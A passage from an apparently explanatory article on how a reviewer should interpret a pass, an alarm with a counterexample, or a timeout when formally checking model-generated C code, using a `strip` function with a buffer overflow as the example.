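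### What to do with a pass, an alarm or a timeout

After a pass, a reviewer should read the harness and the property, then plant a bug to see whether the check catches it. If the harness and property are correct and the check catches the bug, the reviewer doesn't need to search the code for violations of that property on the inputs covered. The time is better spent on requirements that nobody has stated formally, such as what the repaired `strip` should do with the ninth letter.

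An alarm with a counterexample is easier to assess. The reviewer can compile the program with a sanitizer and run it on the reported input. If the error occurs, it no longer matters whether the tool or its models are correct. The reviewer then has to check the callers to see whether the input can arise in real use. If the error doesn't occur, the harness or a library model may be wrong, or the fault may appear only with another compiler or operating system.

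Some real errors may not be worth fixing. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wonders whether bugs that billions of users never encountered are important. That argument is weaker for a new generated program, which has no history of use. Having the model add a missing check is also often easier than establishing that no caller needs it.

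A timeout is no evidence that the program is safe. In Mahmud and colleagues' comparison of C++ programs, sanitizers found errors in 16% of the programs that ESBMC couldn't decide, compared with 11% of those it passed and 9% of those it flagged. An inconclusive result is more likely when code is written to resist analysis, and is then even weaker evidence that the code is harmless.

The reviewer can often make the problem smaller. With an `out` array of two characters and texts of up to three, `strip` has at most 15 paths and still contains the overflow. A pass on the small version wouldn't prove the full one safe, but a violation would show where to look. Because generated code is easy to replace, the reviewer can also ask the model for a version that is easier to check, such as the loop without an `if`. If the check on that version times out too, somebody has to review the code by hand or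 leave it unused.
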